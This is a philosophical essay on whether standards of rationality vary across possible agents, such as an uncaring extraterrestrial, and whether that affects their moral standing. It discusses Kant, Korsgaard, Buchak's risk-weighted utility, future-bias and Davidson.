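# Whether Rationality Varies Across Possible Agents, and Whether That Affects Their Moral Standing

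## The argument from variation and the terms it uses

To have moral standing is to matter morally for one's own sake. Nearly everyone grants that adult humans have it, and many philosophers think they have it because they are rational. On this view, people weigh evidence, make plans and act for reasons, and anything that can do these things deserves respect. Since this explanation doesn't depend on being human, it should cover every kind of rational being. One objection is that "rational" may not mean the same thing for every possible agent. If so, the respect that humans deserve for their rationality might not extend to a very different mind, even if both can be called rational.

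An intelligent extraterrestrial might plan years ahead, follow arguments and find the flaws in bad ones, give up beliefs when the evidence goes against them, and keep its aims consistent, yet care about no one else. It wouldn't be cruel, but it would consider another creature's pain or death only when its own plans were at stake. If it posed no threat and a human killed it painlessly, would the killing wrong it as killing a human would wrong the human?

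In Nautilus, Peter Singer describes asking his students about a friendlier case, whether it would have been permissible for scientists to kill and dissect E.T., the stranded visitor of Steven Spielberg's 1982 film, for some extremely interesting research. The students unanimously say no. But E.T. also gets homesick, and Singer notes that he has more compassion for other species than most humans have, so we can't tell from their answer whether the students are responding to his intelligence, his feelings or his kindness. The uncaring extraterrestrial is intelligent but not kind, and its description leaves open whether it feels anything.

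### Moral standing, moral agents and moral patients

*Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang 2024) states that one can wrong only a being that has moral standing. Someone who smashes a rock may wrong the rock's owner but does not wrong the rock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has standing if there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people more likely to mistreat humans. That may be a good reason to spare a dog, but it is a reason for the sake of humans, and it would hold even if the dog had no standing. Similarly, fear of reprisals from its home planet would be a reason not to kill the extraterrestrial, but it would not be evidence that the extraterrestrial matters for its own sake.

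Philosophers also use the term "moral status". Ouyang keeps "standing" for counting at all and "status" for how much a being counts, while the encyclopedia treats the two as names for one thing. Little hangs on the choice, because the word "full" marks the degree. Full moral standing is the standing that people usually ascribe to an adult human being. At its centre is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. The presumption can give way, perhaps when a great many lives are at stake, but even then there is something to regret. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help the being and a strong reason to treat it fairly. (Utilitarians have a thinner notion. For them standing means that a being's interests enter the calculation of which act is best, and the idea of wronging the being is optional.)

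Two other features of full standing matter for the extraterrestrial. First, all beings with full standing have it equally. According to the encyclopedia, Jeff McMahan lists age, intelligence and temperament among the factors that people think make no difference to how wrong a killing is. So a cold and selfish human has the same standing as a warm-hearted one. Second, the reasons that come with full standing are impartial, meaning they apply to every moral agent, "human, intelligent Martian, etc.", whatever that agent's ties to the being.

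A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and so can do wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, because it can't yet recognise moral reasons. It is doubtful that the extraterrestrial is a moral agent, given how little it thinks about others. But the opening question was whether it is a moral patient, and doubts about its agency don't settle that, since a being can be a patient without being an agent, as the baby is.

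### Rational agents, and three things "rational" can mean

A rational agent forms beliefs based on evidence and acts on reasons it can assess. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reaches a similar definition in stages. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse them or decline to, and a rational agent can also assess them rationally. A cat stalking a bird plausibly acts on a desire, while a person who wants a cigarette can ask whether that desire is a good reason to smoke one. Christine Korsgaard makes the same contrast in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*. She explains that rationality, for Kant, is a capacity to reflect on the reasons for what one believes and does, which is different from intelligence.

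The word "rational" can describe this capacity, the standard the agent ought to meet, or success in meeting it. Similarly, in mental arithmetic, the ability to add is the capacity, the rules of addition are the standard, and getting a restaurant bill right is success. A tired diner who gets the bill wrong can still add. In the same way, someone who makes a foolish decision has failed to meet a standard of rationality but is still a rational agent. Only a rational agent can fail in this way, which is why people don't call a thermostat irrational. According to an essay on OUPblog, most philosophers of the past treated the evaluative sense as central, so that thinking rationally means thinking as one should, though some now object to that assumption.

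Claims about standing nearly always concern the capacity. They also tend to treat it as a threshold, so that any being with the capacity has the same standing, however well or often it uses it. Alternatively, standing could rise with the degree of the capacity. Shelly Kagan ties a being's status to how far it has certain psychological capacities, and Ouyang objects that, other things equal, an adult with a poorer memory would then count for slightly less than her neighbour. Most people find that unacceptable. But defenders of the threshold view have to explain why a capacity should matter so much when skill in using it doesn't matter at all. The claim that all rational agents have the same standing still depends on something like the threshold view.

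### Coherence, reasons and concern for others

Standards of rationality come in two kinds, structural and substantive, and the extraterrestrial relates differently to each. Structural rationality requires a person's attitudes to cohere. *Structural Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. An observer can tell that this person is structurally irrational without judging whether the trip is worth making. Substantive rationality consists in responding correctly to the reasons there are. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race fails to do this, because there are strong reasons against the bet, even though their beliefs and intentions may cohere perfectly.

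Structural rationality constrains an agent's aims very little. The encyclopedia adapts an example from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to murder Jay by the most violent method and believes that no method is more violent than a cleaver. If Jo does not intend to use the cleaver, Jo is incoherent. Jo could restore coherence equally well by giving up the murder or by intending to use the cleaver. Darwall concludes that coherence is a separate requirement, and that adopting a horrible aim does not by itself give Jo a strong reason to use a cleaver.

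The extraterrestrial is structurally rational by description, since its aims and beliefs cohere. Whether it is also substantively rational depends on whether the suffering of others gives it a reason. If such suffering gives every agent a reason, the extraterrestrial fails to recognize one, much as the gambler does, and is not fully rational however well it plans. If the suffering of others gives it no reason, it has no such failing.

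Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, have reserved the word "rationality" for coherence alone. In this sense, calling the extraterrestrial fully rational doesn't settle what reasons it has. Others hold that coherence consists in responding to reasons. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) reject this view in *Which Reasons?*, arguing that structural rationality, or coherence, cannot be identified with responsiveness to reasons of any kind. If they are right, even perfect coherence in the extraterrestrial's thinking will not show what it has reason to do.

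The other half of its description, that it cares about no one, also needs clarifying. Sympathy is concern for another's good. When a colleague gets a paper cut, you may feel a little sorry for her and look for a plaster without feeling any sting yourself. Cognitive empathy is grasping what another person feels, as when you learn that a neighbour has depression and work out that she is probably low. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when a friend's sad face makes you sad and your attention stays on the friend's trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* stresses that a person can have affective empathy or sympathy without the other. People who work with the suffering of others can wear out and stop responding with concern, and someone overwhelmed by another's distress may be too upset to help. Cognitive empathy occurs without sympathy even more easily, as in a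 good con artist, who depends on grasping what other people feel.

So the extraterrestrial lacks sympathy but may read other minds extremely well. (David Hume and Adam Smith often used "sympathy" for what people now call empathy, a word that entered English only in 1909.) Lacking sympathy is also different from lacking a reason to care. A doctor who feels nothing for a patient still has a reason to treat her. The extraterrestrial has no concern for others, but it takes an argument about where reasons come from to show that it has no reason to be concerned for them.

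### The argument in five steps

Philosophers mostly defend or attack the parts of the argument from variation separately. The following reconstruction combines them.

1. Human beings have full moral standing because they are rational agents.
2. So any being that is rational in the same sense also has full moral standing.
3. What counts as rational differs between possible agents, and some of them could be fully rational while having no reason to care about others.
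4. So calling such an agent "rational" does not bring it under step 1.
5. So rational agency does not secure shared standing, which is the claim that all rational agents have full moral standing because they are rational agents.

Many philosophers accept step 1. Kant is its most famous source, but Dean observes in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity* that approaches that draw little on Kant also base morality on respect for some capacity of persons, such as rationality or choice. A newer version, in *Artificial Persons* (2026), which concerns AI, bases moral standing on a set of "moral powers" that a being could have without being conscious or sentient.

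Step 2 seems uncontroversial. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a volume on the subject, reports that few would deny full standing to cognitively sophisticated non-humans, if any exist. But it is hard to know how much this agreement shows, because people asked to imagine a sophisticated alien may well imagine someone like E.T., who reasons much as we do. The phrase "in the same sense" makes that similarity an explicit condition.

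Step 3 is ambiguous because "fully rational" is. If "fully rational" means fully coherent, the example of Jo with the cleaver is nearly enough to establish the step, at least until someone adds the claim about reasons. If it means responding correctly to every reason, the step is true only if the suffering of others gives some agents no reason at all, which many philosophers deny.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because two agents might answer to different standards and still share the capacity that gives humans their standing. If that capacity is the ability to set aims and pursue them in the light of reasons, the extraterrestrial has it, and step 4 fails even if step 3 is true. But if it is the ability to recognise the claims that others have on us, the extraterrestrial may well lack it. A defender of the argument therefore has to say which part of human rationality gives humans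 their standing, and show that the extraterrestrial lacks it.

Callous humans also weaken the argument somewhat. Common opinion gives them full standing, so a lack of sympathy cannot be enough to remove it. A defender would naturally reply that a callous human ignores reasons to care, whereas the extraterrestrial has no such reasons. That may be a real difference, but it is much less obvious why it should affect whether killing them wrongs them.

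### A failed ground is not a lack of standing

If all five steps succeed, rational agency does not guarantee full standing to every rational agent. It doesn't follow that the extraterrestrial lacks standing or that killing it would be permissible, since it may have standing for some other reason.

The conclusion that the extraterrestrial has no standing requires a further premise, that only the kind of rational agency found in humans can give a being standing. Some theories do make sophisticated mental capacities necessary for full standing as well as sufficient. These theories face a familiar difficulty with infants, who don't yet have such capacities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, versions that make these capacities only sufficient are more plausible for this reason, since a being without them could still have full standing on other grounds.

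Sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, is the best-known alternative. Singer holds that equal suffering is equally bad whatever the sufferer's species or planet, so if the extraterrestrial can suffer, its suffering counts. This explains more directly why it would be wrong to hurt the extraterrestrial than why it would be wrong to kill it painlessly. Kagan holds that either sentience or agency is enough for moral standing, where agency means having preferences about how one's life goes. On his view, an extraterrestrial with plans would have standing even if it felt nothing, though not necessarily full standing, because he allows for degrees of standing.

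Other theories base moral standing on relationships, such as being someone's child or belonging to a shared community. The extraterrestrial has no such tie to us. Relationships probably cannot ground standing in the impartial sense anyway, because they give reasons only to those in them.

Basing moral standing on membership of the human species would exclude the extraterrestrial, and critics find it arbitrary to let biology alone decide. A common revision counts members of any species whose normal members have sophisticated mental capacities. The extraterrestrial might qualify if its species is like it. But this criterion depends on those capacities, so its defenders still have to say which ones matter and whether a species of uncaring planners has them.

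## What can differ between rational agents

Step 3 of the argument from variation starts with the claim that what counts as rational differs between possible agents. This can mean at least five things:

- Agents can have different aims and still answer to the same standard. A chess player and a gardener want different things, but each can plan well or badly.
- Agents can meet the same standard by different psychological means. One person keeps her appointments by memory and another by writing them down.
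- A standard can leave something open, such as how much risk to accept, and agents can settle it differently.
- Minds with different limits of memory and computation can answer to different standards. Failing to multiply two hundred-digit numbers in your head isn't irrational, but it might be a fault in a mind that could do it easily.
- Agents can have different basic norms of inference or choice. A creature might expect the future to be unlike the past, and become less confident that the sun will rise each time it does.

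People differ from one another in the first four ways, and hardly anyone thinks these differences affect a person's moral standing. So we need to know which of the five differences step 3 relies on.

### Different aims and different means

Two people get the same offer of a job abroad. One longs to travel and the other wants to stay near her parents, so it may be rational for the first to accept and for the second to refuse. The same standard of rationality may still apply to both, since each chooses what best serves her aims.

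Expected utility theory makes this precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or rationality in choosing means to one's ends. An agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Briggs (2015) explains in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book by Lara Buchak, that the theory requires consistency but does not set anyone's ends. Jo, the would-be murderer with the cleaver, could therefore satisfy it.

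Rational agents can also use different means to meet the same standard. Fear keeps most people away from the edge of a cliff. A creature without fear might stay back because it had worked out the odds of falling, and it would be responding to the same danger. Michael Smith discusses a less obvious case, self-control, with extraterrestrials in mind. Sympathy may sometimes be a means too, since people often notice that a friend is in trouble because they feel for her. If so, an agent that inferred that the friend was in trouble, and helped, would have achieved the same result without the feeling.

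### Attitudes to risk

Suppose you can either take a prize worth 40 to you or toss a coin for a prize worth 100, with nothing if you lose. The numbers are utilities, not sums of money. A second £50 usually matters less to people than the first, which gives them a reason to avoid gambling with money. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 40, so under expected utility theory you should toss the coin.

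Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule that permits you to refuse. She begins by rearranging the usual calculation. List the outcomes from worst to best, and ask how much each one adds to the one below it. The toss gives you at least 0 for certain, plus a half chance of 100 more, so the answer is still 50. But Buchak then allows agents to differ in how much weight they give to a chance of doing better. A function r turns each probability into a weight, and the value of a gamble g is its risk-weighted expected utility:

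$$REU(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(p_i)\,[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})]$$

Here the outcomes run from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best. The utility of xᵢ is u(xᵢ), and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. No outcome is below x₁, so u(x₀) counts as 0. The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises.

If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a half chance gets a weight of only a quarter, so the toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25. The sure 40 has a probability of 1 and is still worth 40, so the agent prefers it. A bold agent might instead use the square root of p. For this agent the toss is worth about 71, so it would choose the toss even over a sure 60.

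Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. The start-up's value drops to 3.10 with r(p) = p² and rises to 4.88 with r(p) = √p.

Buchak considers all these agents rational because an agent needs more than utilities and probabilities to make a choice. It also has to decide how much the worse possibilities matter compared with the better ones. A cautious agent can have consistent values and reason consistently about how to realise them. Buchak doesn't say that everyone should be cautious. She denies that maximising expected utility is necessary for rational preference but, as Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, accepts that it is sufficient.

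Her key example is the Allais paradox. You first choose between an OK prize for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of the OK prize, a 10 per cent chance of a good one and a 1 per cent chance of a bad one. You then choose between an 11 per cent chance of the OK prize and a 10 per cent chance of the good one, and either way you get the bad prize if you don't win. It seems reasonable to choose the certain prize the first time and the chance of the good prize the second time. But no utilities make this pair of choices consistent with expected utility theory, because the first requires 0.11 × u(OK) to be greater than 0.10 × u(good) + 0.01 × u(bad), and the second requires it to be smaller.

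Buchak's rule allows both choices. If the bad prize is worth 0, the OK prize 1 and the good prize 2, and r(p) = p², then the certain prize is worth 1 and the first gamble about 0.99. In the second choice, the chance of the OK prize is worth about 0.012 and the chance of the good prize 0.02.

One reply from defenders of expected utility is that the two choices are really the same. In the same 89 per cent of cases, both options give you the OK prize in the first choice and the bad prize in the second. In the remaining 11 per cent, the two choices are identical. According to the Sure-Thing Principle, cases in which your options have the same outcome shouldn't affect your preference between them. Buchak rejects the principle because she thinks a gamble's value can depend on how all its possible outcomes are spread. A small chance of the bad prize may matter more when the alternative is completely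 safe.

Another reply is to redescribe the outcomes. Getting the bad prize after refusing a guaranteed prize might include disappointment, which makes it a worse outcome than getting the bad prize when nothing was guaranteed. Expected utility theory could then allow both choices. Buchak rejects this reply as well. If it worked, cautious people would simply have an extra aim, avoiding such disappointment, and differences in attitude to risk would be differences in aims.

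A third reply is that a clever bookmaker could exploit the cautious agent. The bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to the first gamble in the 89 per cent of cases where it gives the OK prize. The agent with r(p) = p² still chooses the certain prize. The bookmaker then reveals whether the case is one of the 89 per cent and offers to swap the certain prize for the gamble, for a very small fee. If the case is one of the 89 per cent, the gamble is now worth slightly more than the certain prize, so the agent pays to swap. If not, the gamble offers a 10 in 11 chance of the good prize, which is worth about 1.65 to this agent, so it also pays to swap. Either way, the agent pays a fee for a gamble it could have chosen for free at the start.

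Buchak replies that this trick works only on an agent that makes each choice without thinking ahead. An agent that makes a plan at the start and sticks to it can't be exploited. Briggs thinks both sides have drawbacks, and suggests that there may be no single ideal of rationality, only different levels of idealisation that suit different purposes.

One can reject expected utility theory without accepting Buchak's rule. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) finds expected utility theory too restrictive but objects that Buchak's rule violates Betweenness, the axiom that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. To the agent with r(p) = p², the original coin toss is worth 25, the same as a sure 25. But if a second coin decides which of the two the agent gets, it has a three-quarters chance of at least 25 and a one-quarter chance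 of 100, which is worth 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = 18.75. It's hard to see why randomising between two equally good options should be worth a quarter less than either.

This objection to the rule is serious, but the argument from variation doesn't depend on whether the objection succeeds, because either way the same standard of rationality applies to all agents. If Buchak is right, a single rule covers cautious and bold agents, and each agent settles its own value of r. If her critics are right, cautious agents may be making a mistake, but by a standard that applies to everyone.

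### Attitudes to time

Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember the day before. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. While the nurse checks, he hopes he has already had the ten-hour operation, even though that would mean nine more hours of agony in his life. Philosophers call this preference future-bias. Phillips (2021) quotes the case in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* and reports that many philosophers find the preference obviously rational.

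Future bias can produce odd results. In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) describes Victoria, who can spend a free hour sunbathing or mowing the lawn. She values a tidy lawn at 15 units, an hour of sunbathing at 10, and an hour of mowing at −10. Beforehand, she prefers sunbathing, because it is worth 10 and mowing is worth 5 overall. But Victoria cares only a fifth as much about pleasures and pains once they are past. When the hour is over, she values the sunbathing at only 2, while mowing would have been worth 13, since the tidy lawn would still be worth 15 and the past hour of work would count as only −2. She now regrets her choice, though she has learned nothing new about either option. Dougherty argues that Victoria's change of mind is irrational, and that similar changes lead to irrational actions.

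Future-bias may have an evolutionary explanation. Animals can often avoid future pain but can do nothing about past pain, so those that worried about the future would have done better. An extraterrestrial with a different history might care about past and future pain equally, and so hope for the one-hour operation. This leaves open whether the extraterrestrial has overlooked a reason to care less about past pain or just lacks a habit that we have.

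Knowing that an attitude evolved doesn't tell us whether other rational agents should share it. Evolution presumably has something to do with our ability to count, but the extraterrestrial would still be wrong to think that two and two make five, and we can explain why without mentioning humans. It would help to have a similar explanation of why past pain should matter less.

The obvious justification for future-bias is that no agent can change the past, which could support a norm that applies to all agents. But Phillips reports Parfit's reply that if you were certain to be tortured this afternoon and could do nothing about it, you would still be far more concerned than if the torture were already over. Future-bias is also strangely selective. According to Dougherty, David Brink points out that we have it about pleasure and pain but not about disgrace, and that we lose it when the pain belongs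 to someone far away. Brink suggests that the bias may have an evolutionary explanation without being rational.

These gaps are much easier to explain if future-bias is a fact about creatures like us than if it is a norm of reason. Future-bias might still be permissible. Phillips goes further and argues that nobody can assess it as rational or irrational. She thinks we can assess a preference about pain only if the person could adequately represent both alternatives "from the inside", and that no future-biased preference meets the conditions for assessment. None of these views gives us a reason to call the neutral extraterrestrial irrational. Only those who think future-bias is rationally required would have to do that, and they would need a better reason than the fact that humans feel strongly about it.

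Many people also care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, explains that economists often regard this as rational provided that the value falls by the same proportion with each unit of time. This standard requires a constant discount rate but leaves open what the rate is. One agent might count a benefit a year away at 90 per cent of its value and another at 50 per cent, and both could stick to their plans as time passed. Someone whose discount rate changes with distance from the present may fail to stick to hers. For example, she might think cleaning the gutters today would be twice as bad as cleaning them tomorrow, but hardly care whether she does it in 365 days or 366. If she plans to do it in 365 days, she will want to put it off when that day comes.

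Many philosophers think any discounting of the future is irrational. Callender also argues that future-bias would fail the economists' test, because adding it to their model always causes reversals of this kind. These disputes are over what a single standard requires and how much it leaves open, and the participants generally take that standard to apply to anyone who makes plans.

### Limits of memory and computation

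No finite mind can achieve perfect logical consistency. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for a set of sentences. For 100 independent sentences, it has more than 10³⁰ lines, and a computer that checked a trillion lines a second would need about 40 billion years to finish. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, calls our situation the "finitary predicament" and points out that a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy would still be in it.

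Cherniak sets two standards of rationality below perfection. The lower one is the minimum for having beliefs at all. To meet it, an agent must make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to it, but need not make all of them. Suppose we say that a woman believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. She lives below the dam and wants to survive. If she never drew any useful conclusions from such beliefs, she would never act on them, and there would be no point in saying that she had them. But people often miss a useful conclusion, even an obvious one, and we still say that they have the beliefs it follows from.

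The higher line is what a believer ought to do, which is to make all the inferences that are sound, useful to her and feasible for her. Trying to do more would be irrational, because someone who spent her days deducing trivial consequences of her beliefs would neglect everything else. Many mathematicians want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from axioms they accept. They aren't irrational for not knowing, since nobody has managed to find out.

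Cherniak's norm is stricter for some minds than for others, because what is feasible depends on the mind. A creature with a perfect memory might have no excuse for an inconsistency that you or I could easily overlook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists his view among those that change the standard to suit limited agents, rather than those on which limited agents fail to meet it. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, treats weakening the norms as only one available strategy.

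Even if the standard does change, everyone is in a sense still subject to one norm, which is to make the useful inferences they can. Similarly, a doctor who tells every patient to walk as far as is comfortable gives them all the same advice, though some will walk much further than others. Differences in which inferences agents can make also seem to have little to do with concern for others, since the length of the calculation isn't why the extraterrestrial ignores another creature's pain.

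### How far basic norms could differ

The creature that becomes less confident of each new sunrise differs from us more radically. It takes past sunrises as evidence against future ones, though it isn't short of memory and may want the same things we do. Another creature might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and see nothing wrong with that. Could an agent differ from us in most of its norms at once?

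Donald Davidson argued that rationality could not vary from one agent to another. His argument begins with how we find out what anyone thinks. If you meet a stranger whose language you don't know, and she looks up at a dark sky, makes a sound and opens an umbrella, you suppose that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. But that makes sense only if you also assume that she thinks rain is wet, that umbrellas keep it off, and that she does what she thinks will get her what she wants. You could probably drop one of these assumptions by adjusting the others, but if you dropped most of them, nothing would be left to make her belief a belief about rain. The same goes for her other attitudes, so to interpret her you must find her largely rational by your own standards.

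Davidson thought that fitting this pattern is what makes a state a belief or a desire. On his view, a being whose states broke most of our norms would have no beliefs or desires, so it would be neither an irrational agent nor a rational agent of another kind. If the pattern were only a rule for interpreters, minds that didn't fit it might still exist.

The argument seems to rule out only massive departures from our norms. Cherniak quotes Davidson's claim that an interpreter must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency", and accuses him of slipping from this into a demand for perfect consistency. Davidson doubted, for example, that we could clearly say what should convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak seems right to reply that people often speak and act in ways best explained by inconsistent preferences. He even leaves open whether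 every believer must be able to infer q from p and "if p then q".

Stephen Stich has a deeper objection. On his view, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we are comparing her state of mind with the one we would express by saying "it is raining". The comparison works well for other people, less well for small children or people with severe delusions, and may fail altogether for a sufficiently strange being. That failure would show only that the being is too unlike us for our vocabulary to fit. It might still have a mind, with inner states that carry information about its surroundings, combine in regular ways and guide what it does, even though we couldn't translate those states into English.

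A follower of Davidson can ask what makes these states information about anything. If their connections with the world and with one another follow no pattern we could recognise as sensible, they may not be information at all. Stich can reply that the creature survives, builds things and finds its way home, which would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing in its head were about its surroundings. I think Stich has the stronger argument on whether the creature has a mind, because there is no obvious reason why humans should be able to interpret every mind. But the more successful the creature is, the easier it should be for us to make some sense of it, and the less clear it is that it breaks most of our norms.

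Even if Stich is right, that would do little to support the argument from variation, which requires beings that are rational in a different way from us. If a being is so strange that we can't say it has beliefs, we also can't say it is a rational agent, so it wouldn't be a clear counterexample to shared standing.

### Which kind of variation step 3 needs

Differences in the psychological processes by which agents respond to reasons don't support step 3, because the agents can still have the same reasons. Limits of memory and computation don't support it either. They may excuse an agent for missing a reason that was hard to find, but they are no reason to think that others' suffering matters to one agent and not to another.

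Different aims look more promising. If an agent's reasons all come from its aims, the extraterrestrial may be fully rational and have no reason to care about anyone. But "rational" then means the same thing for it as for us, since the standard for both is pursuing one's aims coherently. So by step 2 the extraterrestrial would seem to have full standing. The same problem arises if the standard leaves concern for others open, as Buchak thinks it leaves open one's attitude to risk. Someone could still deny the extraterrestrial full standing by saying that human standing depends on some further capacity it lacks, but that argument would not rely on variation in what counts as rational.

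So step 3 needs a difference in basic norms, though not a large one. The extraterrestrial could handle evidence and choose means just as we do, and differ only in that another's suffering gives it no reason to act. We could interpret such a being without much trouble, so Davidson's argument doesn't rule it out.

But showing that agents follow different norms is not enough to establish step 3. The creature that doubts each new sunrise follows its own norm faithfully, yet most of us would say that it reasons badly. The extraterrestrial might likewise reason badly about suffering. A defender of step 3 has to show that the norm we recognise doesn't bind the extraterrestrial at all, and describing how the extraterrestrial thinks can't show that.

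## The case for one standard that binds every rational agent

Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, so he would have said that it binds a rational extraterrestrial. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he wrote that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only for humans. He argued that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity. If it rested on human nature or human circumstances, it would hold only for beings who shared them. Kant concluded that it must rest on reason alone.

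Kant took nonhuman rational beings seriously. Herrero Olivera (2021), in *Kant y los otros seres racionales*, finds them throughout his work, from a 1755 essay on the inhabitants of other planets to his *Anthropology* of 1798. Between those works, he wrote that he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited. The *Anthropology* ends with beings who can think only aloud, and Kant asks how they would treat one another. The command not to lie would presumably apply to them as it does to us, though they would have little chance to break it. The same law can therefore require very different things of creatures that are built differently.

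In the same book, Kant admits that we can't say what is distinctive about the rational beings of Earth. We would have to compare them with rational beings from elsewhere, and we have never met any. *Kant's Aliens* (Clark, 2001) quotes his verdict that the problem is "quite insoluble". Kant is discussing anthropology here, not the moral law. But if we know only one rational species, we can't find out by observation which features of our thinking belong to reason and which belong to being human.

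### Schopenhauer's objection

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that the lack of examples of nonhuman rational beings ruined Kant's ethics. He argued that we form the idea of a general kind from the species we know. Since humans are the only species we know to have reason, our idea of a "rational being" comes entirely from humans, and we have no right to lay down laws for other rational beings. He compared talk of rational beings other than humans to talk of heavy beings other than bodies, and suspected that Kant was thinking of the "dear cherubim". He added that when we remove whatever is peculiar to humans, we may remove something that reason can't exist without.

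A Kantian can reply that we don't get the idea of reason by comparing species. Someone who has seen only one chess set can still work out that bottle tops would do for pieces, because the rules define chess and don't require any particular material. Similarly, if an extraterrestrial believes that all its planet's moons are icy and that the light overhead is one of them, it can't consistently deny that the light is icy. We know this without having met it. Kant drafted a similar reply in a passage he later cut from the *Anthropology*. According to Clark, Kant says there that experience can teach people what they are like, but only pure reason can teach them what they necessarily ought to be.

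This answers the complaint about having a single example, but not Schopenhauer's further point. We can tell from the rules of chess that it doesn't need wooden pieces, but it is less obvious that reasons for action don't depend on anything peculiarly human. Perhaps a being has reasons to act only if it cares about something, and perhaps we have reasons to help others only because of how humans happen to care. To rule out these possibilities, a Kantian has to start from features that every rational agent must have and derive the moral law from those alone.

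Schopenhauer's objection also does little to help a defender of the argument from variation. Step 3 of that argument is a claim about rational beings other than humans, and we couldn't make it if we had no idea of such beings.

Schopenhauer admired the ingenuity of Kant's derivation. Kant set aside every desire, feeling and fact about human life, so a moral law could contain only the form of a law, which is that it holds for everyone. He concluded that you should act only on a principle that you could also want as a law for all rational beings. Schopenhauer called such concepts "shells without kernels" and doubted that they could ever restrain a selfish person. But a law can bind people it fails to motivate, as laws against burglary bind burglars. The more pressing worry is whether a law with so little content can require anyone to care about others.

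### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything to valuing everyone

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, uses an example from logic to show how a norm could bind an agent who doesn't accept it. George can't see how to get from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Giving him the rule as an extra premise wouldn't help, because he would have to reason by the same rule to conclude anything from the longer list. The rule applies to George whether he believes in it or not, since he needs it to use his premises at all. Kantians hope to show that an agent is likewise committed to respecting others just by acting for reasons.

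Korsgaard begins with the capacity for reflection that Kant identified with rationality. If someone who wants a piece of cake reflects before eating it, she has to decide whether wanting it is a good reason to eat it. Any answer commits her to a principle, but Korsgaard concedes that it needn't be a moral one. An egoist who always asks what would serve her own interests over her whole life is also following a principle.

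Korsgaard thinks the cake is worth having because it matters to someone, not because it has a value of its own that people detect. A person who decides to eat it is therefore treating her own choice as enough to make something worth pursuing. Korsgaard argues that in doing so, this person values herself as a being who can choose her ends. Kant called this capacity "humanity" and distinguished it from "personality", the capacity to act on the moral law. The extraterrestrial has humanity in this sense, since it sets ends and reflects on them.

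Korsgaard reports two doubts that readers have raised about the argument. One is that something can give value to other things without being valuable itself, just as a rubber stamp can make a passport valid without being a valid passport. Korsgaard now answers that she doesn't need a general rule about where value comes from. We normally show that we value people by treating what matters to them as important. If you treat something as worth pursuing just because it matters to you, you are valuing yourself in the same way.

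The other doubt is about why a person must value everyone's humanity and not only her own. This is the most disputed step in the argument, and *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* (2023) calls it the "Universality of Humanity Claim". The obvious defence appeals to consistency. If my ability to choose makes my ends worth pursuing, then yours must do the same for your ends. Korsgaard herself thinks this isn't enough, because consistency makes me admit that your ends give you reasons but doesn't turn your reasons into mine. In chess, Black can see that White has a good reason to save her queen without having any reason to help her.

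Korsgaard herself defends the view by arguing that reasons are public in the way that meanings are. She relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that no one else could in principle understand, because nothing would then count as using a word wrongly. She thinks that reasons, too, must be things we can share. If I call your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you should offer an excuse. When a student asks to talk and her teacher suggests three o'clock tomorrow, they are reasoning together about one decision.

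In her most important example, a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask him how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it and would think his tormentor was obliged to stop. If he sees himself as one person among others, he has to accept that he is obliged to stop as well.

The uncaring extraterrestrial is a problem for this defence. It understands what you say and knows that you want it to stop tormenting you. If it were tormented itself, it would dislike the pain and try to end it, but it might never resent the pain or think that its tormentor owed it anything. If you asked how it would like the same treatment, it could truthfully answer "not at all" and carry on. It might also accept the fact that it is one agent among many without counting the others' ends as reasons for itself.

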